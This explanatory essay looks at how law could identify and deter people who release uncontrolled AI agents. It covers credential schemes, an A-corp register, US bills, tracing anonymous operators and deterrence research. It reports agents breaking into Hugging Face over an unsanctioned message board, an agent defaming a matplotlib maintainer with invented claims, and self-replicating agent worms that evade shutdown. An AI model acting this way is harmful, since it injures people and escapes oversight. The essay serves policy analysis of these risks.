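Suppose a shopkeeper uses an agent to reorder stock. The shopkeeper goes to an issuer, perhaps a bank or a government office, and shows a passport. The issuer creates a credential, a digitally signed statement that this agent belongs to a customer it has verified. The agent also gets a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages so that nobody without the key can imitate its signature.

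When the agent opens an account with a payment service, it presents the credential and signs a fresh message with its key. The service checks both signatures and looks up whether the issuer has revoked the credential. It records the credential's number but doesn't need the shopkeeper's name. If the agent later places fraudulent orders, the service reports the number and the issuer revokes the credential, so other services that check the credential will turn the agent away. A court can order the issuer to name the shopkeeper.

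Most of this technology already exists. Arbel and colleagues point out that web browsers check websites' certificates in much the same way, billions of times a day. But a basic website certificate proves only that somebody controls a web address, so fraudsters can get one too. For deterrence, the most important step is the passport check.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides agent identification schemes into identity binding, agent IDs and certification. Identity binding establishes who a person or company is and links them to an agent or its actions, much as license plates and a vehicle registry link a car to a driver. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. Certification attaches claims to an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its user has authorized.

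An identification scheme can include serial numbers, certification or identity binding without the other two. A serial number distinguishes one agent from another even if nobody knows who runs either, and an auditor can certify how an anonymous person's agent handles private data. Only identity binding links an agent to a person whom a prosecutor could charge.

Agent IDs still help investigators when an agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents, because the IDs can link the sub-agents' actions back to the agent that created them. Ordinary login tokens can't do this across several services, since each token works with only one. In the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR findings reported by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All of those agents belonged to OpenAI. If they had belonged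 to twenty anonymous people, investigators would have had much more trouble working out whose agents did what.

### Thin identity, thick identity and the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean the link between an agent's action and a responsible person or company. "Thick identity" identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals, which the law could reward or punish directly. They think the law will need both, because people cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. Similarly, if a shop assistant attacks a customer, a law that held only the employer liable would ignore the assistant, who was best able to prevent the attack.

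This argument seems especially relevant to uncontrolled agents. Punishing a releaser who has thrown away the passwords doesn't change what the agent does next, but a threat to the agent's own money might.

It is hard to say what counts as one agent. A model may start several copies of itself, hire another company's model for part of the job, and shut them all down within the hour. Arbel and colleagues try to avoid this philosophical problem by proposing a new legal entity, the Algorithmic Corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public register would list its owners and the public keys that let others check its signatures.

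An AI manager would hold the A-corp's master key and could give other AI systems tokens with narrower powers. One system might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with a valid key or token as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp couldn't escape liability by blaming a sub-agent that misused its powers.

The register supplies thin identity by linking the A-corp to its owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop from the A-corp's need for money. Agents need computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp's property pays for it. A manager may lose everything if it shares the master key with an AI system that has different goals, or if it has to pay damages. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those whose AI systems pursue consistent goals and respond to legal penalties. This prediction is plausible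 for agents that run businesses for years, but much less convincing for an agent whose goal is to cause as much disruption as possible in ten days, because that agent would have no reason to save its money.

The A-corp might also make the judgment-proof problem worse. Its owners would normally lose only what they had invested, so someone could put $500 into an A-corp, release an agent that causes $10 million of harm, and lose only the $500. Courts can disregard this limit when owners provide too little capital or use a company to hide fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want them to do so readily. The limit wouldn't protect owners who ordered the wrongdoing. But many releasers couldn't pay much even if they were personally liable, so registration would be more useful for giving prosecutors a name and courts an account to freeze.

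Registration could also provide a way to stop the agent. If every host and payment service checked the register, canceling the A-corp's keys would cut the agent off from paid computing power even after its owner had lost control of it. A person who wants an agent that nobody can stop therefore has a strong reason not to register it.

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to ask for A-corp credentials voluntarily, because they want to know whom they can sue. They give four reasons why this won't be enough:

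- Some victims never choose to deal with the agent, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle that an AI system is driving.
- A dishonest agent can present false credentials.
- Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer to deal with someone anonymous.
- Other businesses would rather not check, because checking costs money and could lose them customers.

The hospital in the earlier examples is in the same position as the pedestrian.

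The proposed law would require agents taking economically significant actions to belong to a registered A-corp, and would require businesses to check that the agents they deal with do. A business that failed to check might be jointly liable for any harm the agent caused. A milder version would cover only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Kevin Werbach that relies more on rewards. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier, while a higher tier would record who is responsible for it and give that person some legal protection in return. The highest tier would add a bond. The scheme might attract companies that worry about lawsuits, but it offers little to someone who expects never to be found.

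### Bills in Congress and plans elsewhere

Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced it on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is officially a bill "to promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs", and identification is only part of it. The bill would let people choose an agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them, and would require large platforms to give that agent access. In return, the company providing the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), keep auditable records and protect the user's data. The FTC could remove companies that broke the rules.

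Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes standards that would help organizations find every agent on their networks, verify who built and operates it, and cut off its access. According to Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to write the standards. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents, while other organizations could treat the standards as guidance.

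A third bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would require bots to disclose their identity and purpose to the websites they visit, but would not create a register. Brown (2026) notes in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that the bill's definition of a bot expressly includes AI agents.

| Proposal | Who registers or discloses | Information recorded or disclosed | Consequence for unidentified agents | Status |
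|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp register | Owners of A-corps | Owners, public keys, limits on each agent's authority | Businesses must refuse to deal with them | Academic proposal |
| AI AGENT Act | Companies that provide agents to consumers | Provider's registration and compliance; records of the agent's actions | No guaranteed access to large platforms | Introduced July 21, 2026; sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
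| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors, for agents on their own systems | Inventory of agents, with verified builder and operator | The organization can block them | Introduced in the House September 9, 2026 |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Anyone who deploys a bot that visits websites | Bot's identity, purpose and planned use of content | Illegal if likely to burden the site, or if disguised as a person in connection with generative AI | Introduced July 23, 2026; in a House committee in September |

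None of the three bills would require a person to register an agent just because they are running it on rented servers. Warner's bill would give registered agents a right of entry that no agent has today, and unregistered agents would not get it. The Stop Rogue AI Act would help a potential victim notice an unfamiliar agent on its network, which may prevent some harm but would not reveal who sent the agent.

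The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act comes closest to covering the releaser. One part forbids deploying an undisclosed bot in a way "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" a website's operation. Unlike the CFAA, it doesn't require the releaser to have intended a break-in. But the releaser would have a reasonable defense if the chance of such damage was only 30%. The other part covers people who intentionally disguise a bot as a human user. A releaser could argue that the agent adopted the disguise without instructions.

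Blycha and colleagues found no national digital identity system in force that covered AI agents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems, but Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably fall outside that category. Vietnam's National Assembly received a draft law in October 2026 that would extend electronic identity to software and make it possible to link each program to its owner or manager.

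### Why refusal matters

An ID makes a releaser easier to find only if the agent carries one. Suppose that investigators identify 90% of people whose agents have valid credentials and 5% of people whose agents have none. With the first section's other figures, the expected punishment for releasing an agent that has a credential is

0.90 × 0.60 × $500,000 = $270,000

Without a credential, it is still $15,000.

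Someone who values the release at $20,000 would release an unregistered agent, so the law would still fail to deter them. This failure could easily be missed in registration statistics. If 95% of agents carried credentials, investigators could trace about 86% of agents to a person, but someone who deliberately released an unregistered one would still face a 5% chance of being traced.

The scheme works better if services refuse to deal with unidentified agents, because refusal reduces the benefit of releasing one. Let r be the share of the benefit that depends on services that refuse. The law then deters the person if

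$20,000 × (1 − r) < $15,000

which means that r must be more than 25%. For an anonymous operator with a 1% chance of identification, the expected punishment is only $3,000, so r must exceed 85%. An ideologue who values the release at $1 million and faces a 5% chance would require 98.5%. Refusal may not affect such a person much anyway, because the satisfaction of having set an agent free doesn't depend on whether a payment company will open an account for it.

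An agent that translates documents for money needs customers, a way to get paid and usually a rented server. Blycha and colleagues argue that customers, payment providers and server hosts would turn away an unregistered agent, and that its resources would shrink as more organizations joined the registration scheme. They therefore want registration to begin before unregistered agents become common.

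They also acknowledge that refusal doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a computer. They cite an experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the break-ins trivially easy, so the result may be weak evidence about well-defended networks. Still, an agent that can steal computing power doesn't have to rent it. It could also deal in cryptocurrency with people who don't ask for credentials.

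Building an ID into the model wouldn't solve this, because people can modify open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also found that users can remove or forge the marks meant to help trace AI-generated content.

A duty to register could help in another way, by giving prosecutors an easier charge. They might be unable to prove that a releaser intended a break-in, but they could readily show that the agent was missing from the register. If this raised the chance of conviction after identification from 60% to 95%, the expected punishment for an unregistered release would rise to

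0.05 × 0.95 × $500,000 = $23,750

which is enough to deter someone who values the release at $20,000. However, a legislature would have to punish a missing registration as severely as the release itself. With a penalty that felt like losing $100,000, the expected punishment would be only $4,750. A severe penalty would also be very harsh on a hobbyist who forgot to register a harmless agent, so it would make sense to reserve it for people who knew that nobody could stop the agent.

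### Earlier registration schemes

Mexico's experience with prepaid SIM cards suggests that mandatory registration does little when false registration is easy, though one country's experience with telephones is limited evidence about AI agents. Mexico began requiring people to register the cards in 2009, partly to reduce extortion and kidnapping. It repealed the rule about three years later, after a review concluded that registration had not helped prevent or prosecute these crimes. Criminals could use stolen phones or register under other people's names.

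Private certification has gone wrong too. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. They cite 2009 research that found websites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. A dishonest website has more to gain from certification than a website people already trust.

Warner's draft could have the same problem because it would have let the FTC base registration on a company's own attestation, according to Biometric Update. The bill also provides for independent bodies to certify providers, which would be safer if someone oversaw those bodies. Identity binding seems less vulnerable than certification because an issuer can compare a person's face with a passport, whereas nobody can yet guarantee how an agent will behave.

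### Stolen credentials and disguised agents

A stolen credential can be worse than none, because it leads investigators to an innocent person. It also gets the agent past every service that would have refused it. In the example, the unregistered release was worth $5,000 more to the person than the expected punishment, so they would pay up to $5,000 for a stolen credential that restored full access. If stolen credentials cost $200, the scheme wouldn't deter this person.

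A releaser might instead pay somebody to register the agent. The police would then have a real person to question, who might name the releaser in exchange for a lighter sentence. But that person may know the releaser only by an online alias.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) considers several other ways to cheat. Someone could register a harmless agent and then secretly replace its model with a malicious one, or create a swarm of agents that each have a valid identity. To catch a replaced model, the paper proposes recording a fingerprint of the original and comparing the agent's behavior with what that model should do. This might detect a sudden change, but it would be less useful against someone who registered an agent that was dangerous from the start.

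Their system also puts a time limit on a person's authorization of an agent, which could be very useful against uncontrolled agents. If a credential expired every thirty days and only a person appearing on camera could renew it, an agent would lose access within a month of its owner abandoning it. That would still be too slow to stop an agent that can do harm in ten days, and shorter limits would annoy lawful users.

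An agent can also avoid the identification system by pretending to be a person. Brown cites reporting that some bots do this by using the label of an ordinary web browser and connecting through home internet addresses. Chan and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to distinguish people from bots, are unreliable. A website can look for visitors who click faster than a human could, but an agent can evade this check by slowing down.

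Chan and colleagues suggest encouraging identification by having websites offer agents a separate channel, with simpler pages and fewer limits on how much they can do. Most lawful users would probably choose it, and a website could close it during an emergency without shutting out people. Warner's bill takes a similar approach, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't deal with agents that operate a user's browser and appear to be that user. A releaser who wants to avoid identification would therefore have a strong reason to use this kind of agent.

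Websites could make an identification rule for agents much harder to evade by requiring every visitor to prove that they are human, but this would burden billions of people who have never run an agent.

### Anonymity and access

Many people have good reasons to hide who runs an agent. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and suppress unusual ideas. Brown gives the example of a researcher who sends automated requests from different places to see whether a company charges people different prices. If every request had to be labeled as part of the study, the company could change its behavior during it.

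One solution is to verify people without publishing their names. Arbel and colleagues compare this to paying by credit card, where the shop learns that the card is valid and the bank keeps the customer's identity private unless legal process requires disclosure. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that leaves out people's names. A credential might also prove that a real person is responsible for the agent without revealing who.

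These designs differ in how much they help a prosecutor. A credential that nobody can trace protects privacy but doesn't help identify whoever released the agent. If an issuer keeps the names, investigators can get them, but so might a hacker or a government looking for its critics. Requiring a court order would help protect those critics in countries with independent courts. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request the information and when, and they don't think every use of an agent should require identity binding. A reasonable compromise would be to require it for renting servers and moving money, where an uncontrolled agent can do a lot of damage, but not for reading public web pages.

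Refusing agents also gives large platforms power over their competitors. A shopping site could call a rival's agent unsafe and steer customers toward its own. To prevent this, Warner's bill would require platforms to admit registered agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms" and to report refusals to the FTC. The draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to DLA Piper (2026), so smaller services could still refuse any agent. Blycha and colleagues add that the register's operator should be independent of every company that operates or deploys agents.

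A large company would hardly notice a $1,000 registration fee, but a student who runs an open-weight model on a home computer might give up the project or run the agent unregistered. If many harmless agents went unregistered, services that refused them would lose business, and some would stop checking for registration. An agent that someone had deliberately released without control would then be much harder to tell apart from the harmless ones.

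## Finding anonymous releasers who use open models

When an agent carries no identification, investigators have to trace it to a person using whatever evidence the agent and its releaser left. Techdirt describes an August 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, that under the CFAA a person accesses a computer, not the AI agent. Identifying that person is often difficult, and open-weight models make it harder.

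### What an open model takes away

In 2025 attackers used Claude, a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Once Anthropic noticed, it spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, warning victims and working with the authorities.

When a customer uses a hosted model, the developer has an account, which may lead to an email address and a payment card, and perhaps a log of what the customer asked the model to do. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer has neither an account nor a log, and cannot ban the user. A log would have helped to identify the releaser and to prove what they intended.

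Open-weight models sometimes run through a provider, though, because many companies rent out access to them on their own servers. These companies have customer accounts and can ban customers much as Anthropic did, so what investigators lose depends on where the model runs.

| How the agent runs | Who may hold useful records | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Model on its developer's servers | Developer, host, payment company | Developer or host |
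| Open-weight model on another company's service | That company, host, payment company | That company or host |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | Host, payment company | Host |
| Open-weight model on the releaser's home computer | Internet provider | Releaser, or police who seize the computer |
| Open-weight model on hijacked computers | Owners of the computers, internet providers | Each owner separately |

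### What investigators may still have

If the releaser rented servers, the hosting company may have a name, a payment record and the internet addresses the customer logged in from. It may also have the agent itself. An agent usually keeps its instructions and notes in files, so a copy of the server's disk could show investigators what the releaser told it to do, even if no developer kept a log.

Payments can also help identify the releaser. Many cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, and investigators can sometimes trace the funds in an agent's wallet back to an exchange that verified its customer's identity. The agent may also have opened accounts with email services, marketplaces and social networks, which keep their own records.

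Writing is weaker evidence. Instructions can reveal the writer's language, habitual spelling mistakes or a favorite phrase, but these usually suggest a kind of person rather than a particular one. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* discusses a campaign against Taiwan that one security company had analyzed using technical and linguistic clues. Tenable considered whether the campaign was run by a state, a contractor close to the state, or somebody imitating one of these. It thought a contractor was the most likely but couldn't rule out the state. That may be enough for a company planning its defenses, but a prosecutor has to identify a particular person and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

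Investigators have probably solved more cases through offenders' own mistakes than in any other way, and they caught several people who wrote worms like this. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an amateur whose agents breached 14 companies, but who left "a few gaping holes in his work". AI agents can supply the skill to break into a company without making the person who runs them more careful.

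These clues add up. Suppose that the host's records, the payments, the agent's other accounts and the releaser's own mistakes each give investigators an independent 10% chance of finding the releaser. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

which is far above the 7% or so that was enough to deter the person in the first section's example. If the releaser is careful and each chance is only 1%, the total is

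1 − 0.99⁴ = 4%

and the threat fails. In reality the chances aren't independent, since someone who is careful about payments will usually be careful about everything else. The law may therefore face two quite different groups, one that investigators find fairly often and another that they hardly ever find.

### The MJ Rathbun case

The best-documented search for an anonymous operator followed a coding agent's attack on a software maintainer in February 2026. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer on matplotlib, a free plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. The agent, under the account name MJ Rathbun, proposed a change on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Shambaugh closed the proposal as a matter of routine.

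The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. It accused him of prejudice, said he was trying to "protect his little fiefdom" and made up some of the details. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh explained that the agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that hundreds of thousands of people had installed on their own computers, so no company could shut such agents down.

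Nobody claimed the agent at first. Shambaugh asked for help analyzing its activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the agent's record from GitHub. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it was very little help in identifying the software's owner. Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have suggested a time zone. But the agent was often replying to other people, so he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake.

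In a later post on The Shamblog, he asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs, and said the owner could contact him anonymously. To prove they controlled the agent without revealing who they were, the owner should send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This had some of the same effect as using an open-weight model, although each company might still have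 had part of the record.

The operator said they had supervised the agent very little, mostly in messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually told it to reply without checking with them first. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Afterwards they told the agent only "you should act more professional". They also shared the file that set its personality, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down if it was right. The file contained no instruction to attack anybody.

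Shambaugh published his own probabilities on The Shamblog:

- 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval
- 20% that the operator ordered it, or saw it coming and approved
- 5% that there was no agent and a person wrote the post or prompted it in a chat

The speed of the work and the agent's later apology supported the first explanation. But nobody could verify the operator's account, and the operator had a reason to play down their part. Within the 75%, Shambaugh wasn't sure how much of the combative personality the operator had written and how much the agent had added by editing its own file.

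These probabilities would matter in court even if everybody knew the operator's name. A 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack is far too low to prove intent, so a victim would have to argue mainly that the operator was careless. A complete log from a model provider might have quickly shown whether the operator ordered the attack.

The operator apparently shut the agent down at Shambaugh's request, and its GitHub account became inactive. Shambaugh had found a few clues to the operator's location and background, but he kept them private because he did not want a witch hunt. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly named the operator, and no lawsuit or criminal charge over the attack was publicly known.

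*Online harassment is entering its AI era* concludes from cases like this that agents can't be reliably traced to their owners, and that legal action is therefore nearly impossible. That seems too strong, because Shambaugh had only public information. In the United States he could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub and the model companies to hand over their records, though courts usually want some evidence of a valid claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Nobody tried this, so the case is good evidence that a victim can't easily find an operator alone, but much weaker evidence about what police could do. The operator could also still send instructions and switch the agent off, so the agent wasn't fully uncontrolled.

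### One hacker, more than 100 companies

Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (October 2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. A fuller version, Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), adds that the hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours and cost about $50, and the whole campaign cost roughly $5,000. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took.

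A researcher discovered the campaign because the hacker had mistakenly left the control panels of Cairn, an open-source program for coordinating agents, open to anyone on the internet. Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) describes more than 20 open panels that were probably malicious. Fourteen seemed to belong to this campaign, and whoever ran them apparently preferred one hosting network. One open panel exposed the password to an attacker's store of stolen data. But most of the control panels Fagerland found, for various AI hacking tools, required a login. His sample of open panels therefore covers only careless operators and can't be used to estimate how many careful ones there are.

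All this evidence still didn't identify anyone. It isn't even certain that only one person was involved, since Reuters describes a single hacker while Fagerland refers to a group. The agents appeared to use both DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, and Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic. The campaign therefore didn't rely only on privately run open models, and one or more companies may have useful records.

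### Evidence and suspects in other countries

American investigators generally can't order a host in another country to hand over a server's records. Instead, the Justice Department asks the other government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and a court there orders the host to produce them. This can take many months, while a host may delete its login records after a few weeks. The Budapest Convention partly addresses this problem. When one member asks, another must quickly preserve the data for at least sixty days, which gives the first time to prepare a formal request. The United States also has agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia that let investigators in serious cases send orders directly to companies in the other country.

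If the records lead to a person abroad, prosecutors can request extradition, asking the other country to arrest the suspect and hand them over for trial. One obstacle is the rule that the act must be a crime in both countries, which would have protected Onel de Guzman. Another is that many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. The October hacker's language doesn't show where they live, but if they are a Chinese citizen in China, extradition to the United States is very unlikely, because the two countries have no extradition treaty and Chinese law forbids handing over citizens.

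China could still prosecute the hacker, because breaking into computers is a crime there too. The victims' countries would have to share their evidence and trust Chinese prosecutors to use it. American prosecutors could also file charges and wait for the hacker to visit a country that would extradite them. This has worked against other hackers, but it would not stop the agents in the meantime.

A releaser could be harder to extradite than an ordinary hacker. A new crime of releasing an uncontrolled agent won't justify extradition from a country that has no such crime, so prosecutors would be back to hacking laws and proving intent. With the first section's figures and a 10% chance of identification, the expected punishment was $30,000. If only one in five identified releasers lives somewhere that will extradite or prosecute them, it falls to

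0.10 × 0.20 × 0.60 × $500,000 = $6,000

and no longer deters someone who values the release at $20,000.

Delay can also reduce the punishment when investigators find the offender. *A Norwegian Fine After 1,000 Online Attacks* (Teige, 2026) describes a multinational police operation that led to a man in Fredrikstad, whom investigators linked to more than 1,000 attempts to knock online services offline. He accepted a fine of about €1,870, which covered only the attacks recent enough to punish. Someone who released an agent years ago might have a similar defense, because the time limit for prosecution could run from the day of the release even if the agent is still doing harm. A legislature that creates a release offense could prevent this by having the time limit start when the agent stops.

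### When no provider stands in the way

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that ran on an open-weight model and so needed no model provider. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built the worm and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines in 15 trials of seven days each. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network.

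The researchers made the test easy in some ways. Every machine had at least one known weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and all of them could reach each other. A well-run company would be a much harder target. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, which would give defenders more time than they had against Slammer. But the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide.

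Rules that make AI companies monitor their customers would not have affected the worm, because it ran its model on machines it had taken over. There was no account for a developer to ban and no company that a court could have ordered to hand over the log. The computing power was also free, so a real attacker using this method would leave no billing records.

### Agents that outlast their releasers

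Imprisoning a releaser doesn't stop an agent that no longer takes orders, whereas imprisoning a burglar stops the burglaries. The person with the rented servers kept no passwords, so even a full confession wouldn't help police stop the agent. The police would have to find the server and persuade the host to turn it off.

That is straightforward if there is one server and the host cooperates. It is much harder if the agent has copied itself. Suppose that it runs on twenty machines, roughly the average in the Toronto experiment, and that each owner has a 90% chance of finding and removing it. The chance that all twenty succeed is

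0.9²⁰ = 12%

and a single surviving copy could start again.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor copied itself to a vulnerable machine in 33% of attempts. If every copy made one such attempt a day, owners and hosts would have to remove about a quarter of all copies daily to keep the number from growing. Real targets are usually better protected than the test machines, so the removal rate needed today may be much lower.

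An agent that rents its servers legitimately needs money to keep running. If it starts with $2,000, spends $20 a day and earns nothing, it runs out after 100 days. If it earns $15 a day, it lasts 400 days, and if it earns more than $20, it can continue indefinitely. One experimental agent, Kudzu, ran up computing costs but failed to earn money, according to ClawBeat's *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (2026). But this is only one example, and the cost of running a capable model is falling quickly, so a lack of money does not reliably stop agents. Someone who sympathizes with an agent, or is merely curious, could also keep it running with a donation after its releaser has gone to prison.

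Punishment can still discourage the next releaser, which is its main purpose here. Courts could also use sentencing to encourage releasers to keep some control over their agents. They already reduce sentences for defendants who cooperate, as David Smith and Mirai's creators did. A releaser who had kept a working shutdown key could offer it in return for a shorter sentence. If releasers knew this in advance, a few might keep the key, but only if they feared being caught.

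### Duties on hosts, payment companies and model sites

If investigators can't rely on a developer, legislators can impose more requirements on the other companies an agent needs. Server hosts are the most obvious choice because they can identify customers and turn off machines. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. A rule aimed at releasers would have to cover domestic customers too.

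Checking every customer is expensive when very few are dangerous. Suppose a host has a million customers, ten of whom would release an uncontrolled agent, and that identity checks cost $2 each and deter five of the ten. Checking everyone costs $2 million, or $400,000 per release prevented. A release in the earlier examples caused $200,000 of expected harm, so on these figures the checks aren't worth it unless they also prevent enough ordinary fraud. But if the host checks only the 50,000 customers who rent machines powerful enough to run a capable model, and these include all ten, it spends $20,000 per release prevented, a tenth of the expected harm.

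Besides costing money, the rule would create privacy risks, since a million stored passport scans would pose the same risks as a register of agents' owners. Small hosts would find the paperwork harder than large ones would. Some customers would move to countries without the rule, probably including a disproportionate share of the people it was meant to catch.

Hosts could instead have a duty to act when somebody reports an agent. This avoids checking every customer, but hosts would also receive mistaken and malicious reports. Imagine that a host receives 1,000 reports in a month, of which 50 concern uncontrolled agents and the rest concern ordinary programs. If it suspends everything for a day while it investigates, and each wrongful suspension costs a customer $200, the total cost is

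950 × $200 = $190,000

or $3,800 for each uncontrolled agent it stops. That seems reasonable when an agent may be attacking a hospital, but much less so when it has posted a rude comment. The law could limit immediate suspension to reports of break-ins, theft and danger to people, and penalize false reports.

A removal duty should also require the host to save a copy of the disk before turning the machine off. Otherwise, a host that complies quickly might destroy the only record of the releaser's instructions.

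Banks and most cryptocurrency exchanges already have to identify their customers, and the issuers of some dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can freeze the money in a wallet even if nobody knows who owns it. Freezing an agent's wallet would stop it from renting new servers. But no company can freeze Bitcoin in a wallet whose key only the agent holds, and a mistaken freeze could leave an innocent person unable to pay rent.

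The weakest case is for requiring sites that distribute open-weight models to identify everyone who downloads one. If 500,000 people have downloaded the model an agent uses, the site's records would give investigators 500,000 suspects, and the releaser may have got a copy from somebody else. Every student and researcher would also have to show identification to study a public model. Such records would add little for a popular model, though they could be useful for a very dangerous one that only a few hundred approved people may download. Removing a popular model from the site after a disaster would not delete existing copies.

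## What studies of computer crime show about deterrence

The chance of getting caught generally deters crime more than the severity of what follows, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin argues in *Deterrence*. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment second and its severity last.

Researchers measure deterrence in three main ways. Some count offenses before and after a sudden change, such as a police crackdown. Some compare places with different arrest rates or sentences. Others ask people how likely they think arrest is and whether they break the law. All three methods can mislead. Police often start a crackdown when crime is unusually high, so crime might have fallen anyway. A violent city may have a low arrest rate because it has more crime than the police can handle. People who have offended many times without getting caught may think the risk is low because of that experience.

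In the first section's model, a 10% increase in the chance of identification had the same effect as a 10% increase in the sanction. One reason why real people might respond more to the first is that getting caught is unpleasant even without a conviction. Suppose that a police raid, a seized computer and months of worry feel as bad as losing $100,000, and that a conviction still feels as bad as losing $500,000. With a 60% chance of conviction, identification costs the releaser an average of

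$100,000 + 0.60 × $500,000 = $400,000

A 10% increase in the chance of identification then raises the offender's expected loss by 10%, while a 10% harsher sentence raises it by only 7.5%.

Most research on deterrence concerns ordinary crime. There are fewer studies of computer crime, and it is often hard to tell why attacks fell. Suppose police arrest a man who sells attacks on websites, and attacks on British computers fall by 20%. Other people may have stopped because they fear arrest, which is deterrence. The man may be unable to continue from a cell, which is incapacitation. His customers may have switched to another seller or started attacking French computers, which is displacement. The number of attacks on Britain could fall by the same amount in all three cases.

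### Attacks after countries joined the Budapest Convention

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) studied whether these attacks became less common in countries that enforced the Budapest Convention. It used records of attacks on computers in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Twenty-three of the countries had joined the convention, twelve of them with reservations, opting out of particular duties.

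Enforcing the Convention reduced attacks by an average of 11.8%. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2017), attacks fell by up to 68.7% in countries that joined without reservations but did not fall in countries that joined with them. One reservation that mattered concerned preserving computer data for investigators in other countries. This suggests that attackers cared about whether police could trace them across borders, which fits the general finding about certainty.

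The study also found that attacks increased in countries that did not enforce the Convention, which the researchers attribute to displacement. If two countries have 100 attacks each, and attackers move ten from the one that joins the Convention to the other, the first has 90 and the second has 110. The gap is 20, although the total hasn't changed. A comparison between members and non-members can therefore overstate how many attacks the Convention prevented. Countries that joined may also have improved their network security at about the same time.

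An earlier study, *Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), used data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and estimated that joining the Convention reduced attacks originating in a country by 16% to 25%. This is closer to measuring whether a law deters a country's own residents. But people often attack through hijacked computers abroad, so part of the reduction may reflect attackers who routed their traffic through another country instead of stopping.

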